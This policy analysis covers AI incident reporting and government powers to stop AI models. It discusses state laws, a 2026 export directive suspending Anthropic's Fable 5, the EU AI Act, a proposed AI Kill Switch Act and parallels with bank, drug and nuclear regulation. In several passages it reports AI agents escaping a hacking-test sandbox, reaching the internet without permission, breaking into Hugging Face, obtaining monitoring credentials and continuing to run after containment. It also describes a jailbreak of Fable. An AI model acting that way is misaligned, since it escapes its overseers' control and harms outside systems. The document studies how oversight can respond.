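On 4 October 2026, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI strategy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations (MeriTalk, 2026). If capability doubles every four months, the best models will be about twice as capable by then as when the work began.

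After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. The accounts by Hoefer and MeriTalk mention no law requiring this. Clayton said on 17 October that the force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that developers did not already have such a duty. He presented the force's work as building on the voluntary White House accord.

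A president can give orders to federal agencies but generally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report large training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Unless the administration names a legal basis, the new demand is best understood as political pressure. Companies may well comply anyway, because they want to win government contracts and avoid stricter rules.

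"Immediately" also needs a starting point. If it means immediately after discovery, Anthropic might have told the Philadelphia police up to two weeks sooner, but the nine weeks before discovery would have been the same. At its first formal meeting, the force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting breaches and other incidents. He could define the starting point in that process.

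### Near misses

None of the three states requires developers to report near misses, which are events that could easily have become incidents but didn't. Hoefer writes that researchers at GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommend that reporting rules cover near misses and encourage companies to report early and candidly. Federal guidance from October 2026 provides a voluntary channel for reporting them.

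There is a strong case for including near misses in reporting requirements, because disasters are too rare for regulators to learn much from them alone. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission about six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. A regulator who knew about the earlier incident could have asked what OpenAI was doing to stop it from happening again.

The main objection is the volume of reports. When OpenAI simulated coding work, its monitor raised a serious flag for Astra about once in every 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a company whose agents did a million such tasks a day would get more than 600 serious flags daily. No state office could investigate them all, and most would probably turn out to be minor.

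A workable rule could require prompt reports of a few clearly defined events, such as unauthorised internet access, and monthly totals for everything else. Totals would be enough to show whether a kind of failure was becoming more common. The rule would also have to define which problems count towards the totals. Otherwise a company with careful monitoring would report more problems than a careless one and look more dangerous.

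### Confidentiality and the fear of prosecution

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Officials may pass the reports to other parts of government, but in California and Illinois they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The laws provide no way to warn other developers, although a competitor may be running the same software with the same flaw. They also don't require the developer to tell the victim, unless the victim is the authority that should receive a 24-hour report.

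The public will get an anonymised yearly summary of incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers might easily guess which company was involved, and the agencies may have to leave out much of the useful detail.

A report that is kept from the public can still be used in court. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Another developer would need these details to avoid the same mistake, but a prosecutor or the victim's lawyer would look for them too. California's law gives companies no immunity for what they report. In Illinois, one copy goes directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under the Act.

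Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, thinks the worst outcome would be companies hiding problems because they expect punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares AI incidents to product recalls, where companies often find defects that outsiders could not see. He favours incentives to disclose, combined with credible consequences for companies that fail to act. Buie-Moltz reports both views in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*.

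American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for crimes or accidents. The scheme works partly because NASA has no power to punish anyone. Under an equivalent scheme for AI, companies would need to report to a body separate from the attorney general. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve, because there are only a handful of companies, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots.

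The federal government is sending developers mixed signals. Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with them, but he also says of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The government could pursue both aims by promising not to use a promptly filed report as evidence against the company, while still letting victims claim compensation. The AI Incident Reporting Act would go part of the way. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* says that reports would be confidential and would not waive a company's legal protections, but the Commerce Department could still use them to enforce the law. Each day of failing to report would be a separate offence, so penalties would add up quickly.

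### What an agency can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but SB 53 sets no deadline for the review and gives the office no power to stop a model. The reporting sections of the New York and Illinois laws are similar. A developer could report within 72 hours, and the report could then go unread for weeks without anyone breaking the law. The office might pass the report to someone with more authority, such as the governor or a federal agency, but that would add another round of escalation.

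The agencies also have to work out which incident reports are urgent. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists this among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also calls on the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. A company can currently meet the requirement by giving the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. This may be enough to raise an alarm, but an official would need the agent's logs to judge whether the danger was over.

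Judging those logs takes technical staff, and agencies and companies are all recruiting from the same small group of people. One of the Carnegie report's authors has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Another has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

New York may be able to adapt faster than the other two states. Its new office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the office might clarify whose knowledge starts the reporting period without waiting for the legislature. California's Department of Technology must review some of SB 53's definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "critical safety incident".

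## What can governments order in an AI emergency?

The reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois don't let an agency stop a model. Stopping one requires an emergency order, a binding government order that takes effect before the usual hearing or review. The US government used one against Anthropic in June 2026, under a law written for exports.

### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to word requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Most of the times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's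 Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Time (US Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon called administration officials; at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning |
| Friday 12 June, morning | Officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
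| 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received the written directive |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lost access to Fable |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department let approved US organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access |

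The shutdown came about a day after Amazon's call and less than five hours after the directive. In July, OpenAI also took about a day to begin containing its own agents after a monitoring alert. A government can evidently act as fast as a company once it believes a warning.

The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign nationals in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

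He relied on two legal provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that a particular export needs a licence, because the item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, called an "is-informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation.

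### Was there an emergency?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known.

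Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models, and several weaker ones found the same flaws, according to its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do this, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. These are Anthropic's own tests, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

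The best argument for the order is that officials couldn't be sure of this on the Friday. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous to release publicly. If people could easily jailbreak Fable, they might get much the same abilities. But officials could have checked within hours how serious the jailbreak was by giving the same requests to older models. Anthropic's statement that evening already included the results of such a comparison.

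Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports. Kessler named CAISI as the office that assesses models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

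### Who lost access, and for how long

The order was fast but imprecise. Its stated target was foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans and the security teams that were using Mythos to find and repair flaws. Rozenshtein warned that controls on a model might keep foreign researchers at Anthropic from fixing the problem the government was worried about. The department did not exempt the company's foreign staff from the Mythos restrictions until 26 June.

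By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The company had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

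The order therefore took about a day to impose and 18 days to lift. The new classifier took up some of that time, but the published accounts don't show how much. The department also hadn't published any conditions for lifting the controls. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked for those conditions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had been told the facts and given a chance to fix the fault.

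A government can reasonably issue an emergency order on weaker evidence if it can review and lift the order quickly. Suppose a shutdown costs $20 million a day and would prevent an attack costing $2 billion. If officials can lift the order after two days, it is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2 per cent. If lifting it takes 18 days, the chance has to be above 18 per cent.

### The legal objections

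Lawyers disagreed about whether using an AI model counts as an export at all. A user who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already apply.

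The order's scope was also hard to reconcile with its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule on military intelligence applies to specified countries, but Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country. The government could argue that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a competitor can partly copy the model by training another one on its answers. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail because the same regulations don't treat releasing finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein, however, called the legal authority plausible.

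No court settled the question while the order was in force. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. An emergency order can easily have its full effect, good or bad, before a judge rules on it, so the most important checks are those officials must complete before issuing it or within a few days.

Critics also suspected favouritism. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for limiting military use of its models, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to applying export controls selectively to a disfavoured company. An official told Axios that other models had not reached Mythos's level. That might justify treating Mythos differently, but it doesn't explain the order against Fable if weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report.

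Anthropic did not object to the power itself. It wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The order also affected other companies. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary system. A request backed by that threat can take effect faster than any formal order, and it leaves a company with no order to challenge in court.

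### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives the European Commission explicit powers over general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to use these powers, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

| Power | What the Commission needs first | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | A stated legal basis and purpose | The Commission sets a deadline in each request |
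| Evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code | Consultation with a board of member states, and either inadequate documents or a systemic risk to investigate | The Commission sets a deadline for access; the Act sets none for the evaluation |
| Require safeguards against a systemic risk | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Normally at least 10 working days for the company to respond |
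| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A judgment that this is necessary and appropriate | Normally at least 10 working days for the company to respond |

The Act also sets up a panel of independent scientists who can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and an alert can prompt an evaluation. Before demanding access or measures, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company then offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A company that refuses to hand over information, give access or carry out a measure risks the fines described earlier.

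The ordinary route could easily take six weeks: two for the documents, two for an evaluation and two for the company's response. The first two figures are rough guesses, and the total leaves out the Commission's own deliberation. If capability doubles every four months, the best models would be about 1.3 times as capable by the end.

In an emergency, the Commission could act faster. The Act doesn't expressly require an evaluation before the Commission restricts or withdraws a model. The rules on hearings, which come from an older EU law on product safety, let an authority act before hearing the company if the matter is urgent, provided it holds the hearing as soon as possible afterwards and promptly reviews the measure. So the Commission could probably match the speed of the American directive, which included no duty to review.

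An EU order would also be easier to carry out precisely, because it would apply to a market rather than a nationality, and online services routinely block users by country. But the Act largely exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. That exemption could cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, at least until its developer offered it to customers.

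There seems to be no public case yet of the Commission restricting or withdrawing a model under these powers, so it is hard to know how long each step takes in practice or how readily the Commission would call a case urgent.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would give the secretary of homeland security a dedicated power to order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The company would have to keep the technical means to stop its system and use them when ordered, and officials could not stop the system directly.

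The bill covers systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A start-up whose first model became hugely popular in January would therefore fall outside the bill until the following January, unless the department changed the definition, which it must update every year.

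An order requires a "covered incident". Any of these would qualify, as long as it happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown software.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its weights.

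These triggers are much broader than those in the state reporting laws, because three of the four don't require anyone to have been hurt. But the secretary must determine that an incident has already occurred. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds more preventive than the bill is.

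The rival FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could use that power earlier, but they would have to justify it with a prediction instead of an event that had already happened.

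An order under the Kill Switch Act must be proportionate to the incident. The department could make companies build in options milder than a full shutdown, such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability or returning users to an earlier version. In the Fable case, an order to block one type of request might have been enough. A company that received an order would have to save the model's weights and records, warn users where possible and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check.

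The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so the company would have an answer within a week of the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order has no expiry date, so a mistaken one could last for months if the department ignored the request and the court was slow. If the order lapsed unless the secretary renewed it, the government would bear the burden of delay.

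Fines could reach up to $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million for other violations. The larger fine exceeds a day's revenue for any company that takes in less than $7.3 billion a year. A bigger company might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days than to comply, although the government could also ask a court to intervene.

The bill sets deadlines for appeals but none for issuing an order. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, after which the homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would then have to carry out the order "as soon as practicable". The bill would allow this whole process to take a day or more than a month.

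### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The bill probably would not cover the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened during a hacking test and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing. Most of the activity also came from a model that OpenAI had not offered to anyone, while the bill applies to companies that make the technology available to others.

A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) as something that happens in a controlled environment. Anadolu reports that a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, which might help meet the other requirement. Lawyers could take days to settle these arguments. The earlier warning signs might fit the triggers better. In May, an agent tried to get round an internet block while doing a spreadsheet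 task in ordinary training, which is not obviously structured testing.

Even a perfectly drafted emergency power would not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI didn't know about it until a week after it had ended. If officials had known that the package service had crashed, they could have done more good on 6 July by forbidding OpenAI to restart the tests until someone had explained the agents' behaviour.

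The bill would have applied to neither of the summer's two emergencies, although Lieu cited the abilities of Fable and Mythos as a reason for it. The Fable case would have fallen outside the bill because Amazon's researchers had persuaded the model to help them, and nobody claimed that it had escaped control or hidden anything.

### The arguments over the bill

Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down AI systems that escape control. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, says in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their own systems. OpenAI's experience supports his point, because a version of its research model was still running more than a week after containment began.

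Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that companies might do only what the rules require instead of competing on safety. American law would not bind Chinese developers. He also considers any government kill switch for an information technology extraordinarily dangerous if officials abuse it.

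His doubts about speed are reasonable for an attack that unfolds in 13 hours, but less so for a model that stays dangerous for weeks. The June directive partly supports his fear of abuse, but it also shows that officials already have an improvised switch, with fewer limits than the bill would impose. Lieu's bill would require a finding that an incident had occurred, a proportionate response, a quick appeal and a report to Congress. It would not, however, stop a future administration from using export law again.

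The draft bill on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. This suggests the bill was not a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", a concern Reason also reports. The timing may explain why the bill fits the breach so badly.

Ted Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If that doesn't happen, he will have to reintroduce it, but its prospects will be better because Democrats will control both chambers and he will be one of their leaders in the House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, may go ahead with a new version without her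 Republican co-author. Her version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build their successors.

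## How do financial, drug and nuclear regulators act in hours or days?

US officials had to adapt an export law to shut down Fable 5. Financial, drug and nuclear regulators also stop dangerous activities at short notice, but their rules settle most of the legal and practical questions in advance. In the United States, the main agencies are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

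| Mechanism | Trigger | Who acts | Speed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market halt | The S&P 500 share index falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close | Exchanges, automatically | Almost instantly | Trading restarts after 15 minutes, or the next trading day after a 20 per cent fall |
| Bank closure | The bank can't pay its depositors or is unsafe | The authority that chartered the bank; the FDIC then takes over | Hours to days | An inspector general investigates costly failures |
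| Clinical hold | A drug trial puts people at unreasonable risk, or the FDA has too little information to judge | An FDA division director | Immediately, by telephone if necessary | The FDA explains its reasons in writing within 30 days |
| Emergency use authorization | The health secretary declares that an emergency justifies it | FDA | Days to weeks | The FDA can revoke it |
| Nuclear operating limit | Required safety equipment stops working | The plant's operators | Shutdown within set hours | The plant notifies the NRC within four hours of starting to shut down |
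| Immediately effective order | Danger to the public, or a wilful violation | NRC | Immediately | The company can demand a hearing |
| Emergency departure from a nuclear licence | The public needs protection at once and the licence allows no adequate alternative | A licensed senior operator | Immediately | The plant notifies the NRC within an hour |

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups. Most of its deposits were in accounts above $250,000, the limit of FDIC insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, about a quarter of its deposits, and had asked for roughly $100 billion more by Friday morning. California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning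 and put the FDIC in charge. On Sunday evening, the federal government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, and customers could use their money on Monday.

The FDIC normally has to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank, which would probably have left the uninsured depositors with losses. The guarantee therefore needed an exception, which two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had to recommend. The Treasury secretary then had to agree after consulting the president. This took one weekend, partly because the law already specified who had to approve the exception.

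Supervisors had acted more slowly before Silicon Valley Bank failed. In November 2021, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve found that it might not be able to turn enough of its assets into cash in a crisis. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the bank had only partly fixed this when it failed 16 months later. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* notes that they then spent more than seven months drafting a memorandum to make the bank fix its problems, and that the bank failed before they delivered the memorandum.

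The supervisors already had access to the bank, which still had 31 of their findings to resolve at the end of 2022. But they had no clear rule for when to move from requests to orders. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Federal Reserve's procedures for escalating concerns often lacked measurable criteria.

Supervisory culture had also changed. Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023) reports that, from 2018 to 2021, managers expected supervisors to gather more evidence before considering action. Between 2016 and 2022, banking assets grew by 37 per cent while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 per cent, so assets per supervisor rose by about 41 per cent.

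Since 1991, regulators have had to act by set deadlines when a bank's capital, its cushion against losses, falls below fixed levels. Silicon Valley Bank's official capital looked healthy until shortly before it failed because the calculation left out most of the fall in the value of its bonds. The GAO has therefore examined triggers tied to unsafe practices instead of capital. Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, also had serious and persistent problems, but JD Supra reports that the FDIC issued an interim downgrade only the day before the bank failed.

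### Automatic trading halts

US stock trading halts automatically for 15 minutes when the market falls by 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent, to give traders time to check their information and find buyers. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of a normal day. In March 2020 the market reached the 7 per cent limit on four days, once within about four minutes of opening. A later review by exchanges and brokers concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

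China had a much worse experience in January 2016 with trading halts at 5 and 7 per cent. The halts closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator then abandoned them. The two limits were very close together. One explanation for the closures is that traders who expected a halt rushed to sell before it, which pushed prices down to the limit. Economists disagree about how strong this effect is.

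### Drug trials

A company that wants to start testing a new drug on people must apply to the FDA and wait 30 days. The trial may then begin unless the FDA issues a clinical hold, which FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way. The FDA doesn't have to prove that the drug is harmful, because too little information about the risks is reason enough. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, it tries to resolve the problem with the company before issuing a hold.

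Once the FDA puts a trial on hold, the trial can't resume until the FDA allows it. The company has to answer every problem listed in the order, and the FDA must reply within 30 days of a complete answer. If the reply is late, the trial stays on hold, whereas a new trial can begin if the FDA doesn't respond in time.

Companies have 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, and seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. The seven days start when the company first receives the information, but the 15 days start only once it decides that the reaction qualifies, which leaves more room for delay.

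In many large trials, the company doesn't know which patients are getting the drug. An independent data monitoring board does, and it compares the groups as results come in. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a board used the usual 5 per cent limit at every check, a drug with no effect would have about a 14 per cent chance of crossing it in five checks, and 19 per cent in ten. Boards therefore agree on stricter limits before the trial begins. Under one common scheme with five checks, a result crosses the limit at the first check only if chance would produce one that extreme in about one in 200,000 trials, and the limit loosens to about 4 per cent by the last check.

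In December 2006, the board monitoring a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib found that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the other group. If the drug had no effect on survival, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The board recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer did so the same day, two days after its executives had praised the drug to investors. Pfizer made the final decision, but continuing would have been very hard to justify.

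Emergency use authorisation lets the FDA allow a product sooner. In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise a medicine that "may be effective" if its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative is available. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for authorisation of their Covid vaccine on 20 November 2020, and the FDA granted it 21 days later. But the lower standard of evidence makes mistakes more likely. In March 2020, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some Covid patients. It withdrew the authorisation 79 days later, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work.

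### Nuclear power

A nuclear plant's licence lists equipment that must work while the reactor is running and sets a time limit for repairs. If a backup diesel generator fails, for example, the operators typically have 72 hours to fix it before they must begin shutting down. For failures that have no rule of their own, the standard limits for a common type of reactor require operators to begin to act within an hour, stop the nuclear reaction within seven hours and cool the reactor down within 37. The operators don't have to calculate the chance of an accident or wait for the NRC to decide.

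The plant also has one hour to report an emergency to the NRC, four hours to report that it has started a shutdown its licence requires, and eight hours to report serious damage to a main safety barrier. The NRC says it needs these reports because it may have to act immediately or may need accurate information to answer public concern. Once the plant declares an alert or anything more serious, it has an hour to start sending data from its computers, according to the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations.

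If the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) thinks the public is in danger, it can order a shutdown that takes effect before any hearing. The company can then ask for the order to be set aside on the ground that it rests on mere suspicion. In March 1987, the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control room operators had been sleeping on duty. None of the plant's reactors restarted for about two years.

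The operators had been sleeping on duty for months, although the NRC had inspectors based at the plant. ABC17 News reports that each US plant typically has two of these resident inspectors. They can enter the control room without an appointment, but two people can't watch every shift.

In another case, the NRC knew about the danger and still waited. In late 2001, its staff drafted an order for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by 31 December so that inspectors could look for cracks. The NRC then accepted the company's offer to run the plant only until mid-February. During the shutdown, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about 15 centimetres deep in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed largely to limit the company's costs, and that staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger.

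A nuclear plant may depart from its licence in an emergency only if the public needs protection immediately and no adequate action within the licence is apparent. A senior operator who holds a personal licence from the NRC must approve the departure first. The operator doesn't need the NRC's permission, but the plant must report the decision within an hour.

### What the fast procedures have in common

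Across the three industries, the fastest procedures combine a measurable trigger with a default action, such as halting trading or shutting down a reactor. The person who acts already has the legal authority to do so, and a review comes afterwards. Inspectors with direct access can find problems that the company hasn't reported.

Regulators had the legal authority to act sooner on Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 and the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2001, but they also had discretion, and they delayed while they sought more certainty. Giving inspectors access does little good unless certain findings require someone to act.

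### What would carry over to AI

Leaders of three AI companies have proposed regulators modelled on older ones. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares today's models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse a release if a model poses unacceptable risks. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, prefers a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes starting with voluntary reviews of up to 30 days and making them compulsory once the tests prove reliable. Sam Altman favours something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Claims Journal (2026) reports that in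 July 2026 the White House was considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

All of these bodies would need triggers. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) argue that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. Tests become too easy, results are uncertain, and a model can change after it passes. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter, which leaves as long a gap between updates as there is between quarterly board meetings. The bank's capital ratio also shows the risk of choosing a number because it is easy to measure.

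Nuclear operating limits suggest a partial solution, because they depend on whether a plant's safeguards are working. An AI company could set similar limits for its monitoring software, its logs and the network block around a sandbox. If one of these failed, staff would have to restore it within a few hours or stop the run.

Under an eight-hour limit, the OpenAI staff who investigated the 27 June alert would have had to close the agents' route through the package service, or stop the run, by the next day. That would have ended the agents' access about a week sooner, though it might not have prevented the attack in July.

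This approach would be less reliable for AI than for a reactor because an AI system might interfere with its monitoring. OpenAI's agents gained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and models often recognise when they are being tested. An AI company would need some monitors on separate systems that its agents couldn't reach.

It would also need to plan for false alarms, as data monitoring boards do. Suppose a company tests ten successive versions of a model, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 per cent. Staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore alarms, so the company should fix the number of tests and the limits that trigger an alarm beforehand. Stricter limits would miss more real problems, though, and a board can't use past trials to choose limits for a new danger.

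A default stop is fairly easy to apply to a training run, because the company can save the model and resume later. It can also withdraw an online service, though customers may depend on it. Downloadable models are harder. eCFR's *Termination* requires a company to end its trials and recall the drug when the FDA terminates an investigation, but a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so any review has to come before the release. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 1.2 during a 30-day wait, which seems a modest drawback when the release can't be undone.

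What happens if the reviewer runs out of time also matters. Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules, the evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if testing missed its deadline (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A new drug trial can also begin if the FDA does not respond in time, but the agency can still stop it on any later day.

The older regulators can act quickly partly because companies need their permission to operate. A bank needs a charter and a reactor needs a licence, but no US law requires a licence to train a frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers as organisations rather than particular models or uses. This would suit emergency powers because the regulator's authority would also cover models a company never releases, like the one behind most of the Hugging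 Face breach.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case for inspectors, arguing that AI companies, like large banks, are complex, change quickly and have reasons to game predictable checks. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank groups. The essay counts three to six frontier AI companies in the US, so a team of 20 for each would require at most 120 people. That is affordable, but experts are scarce and most work for the companies.

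One way round the shortage is to use outside evaluators. In *Send them in*, Leicht wants the government to secure their access to AI companies and give them a direct line to officials. This could shorten detection and escalation, but it wouldn't shorten deliberation much, because an official would still have to decide how to respond. A data monitoring board can decide faster because its members agree on stopping limits before they see any results. AI evaluators could do the same by publishing in advance which findings would lead them to recommend a stop.

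Another way is to give legal duties to experts who already work at the company, as the NRC does with senior operators. An AI regulator could license the engineers who watch large training runs and require them to stop a run when a safeguard fails. They would know the systems better than a visiting inspector. Their employer would still control their pay and promotion, so they would need protection from dismissal for stopping a run in good faith.

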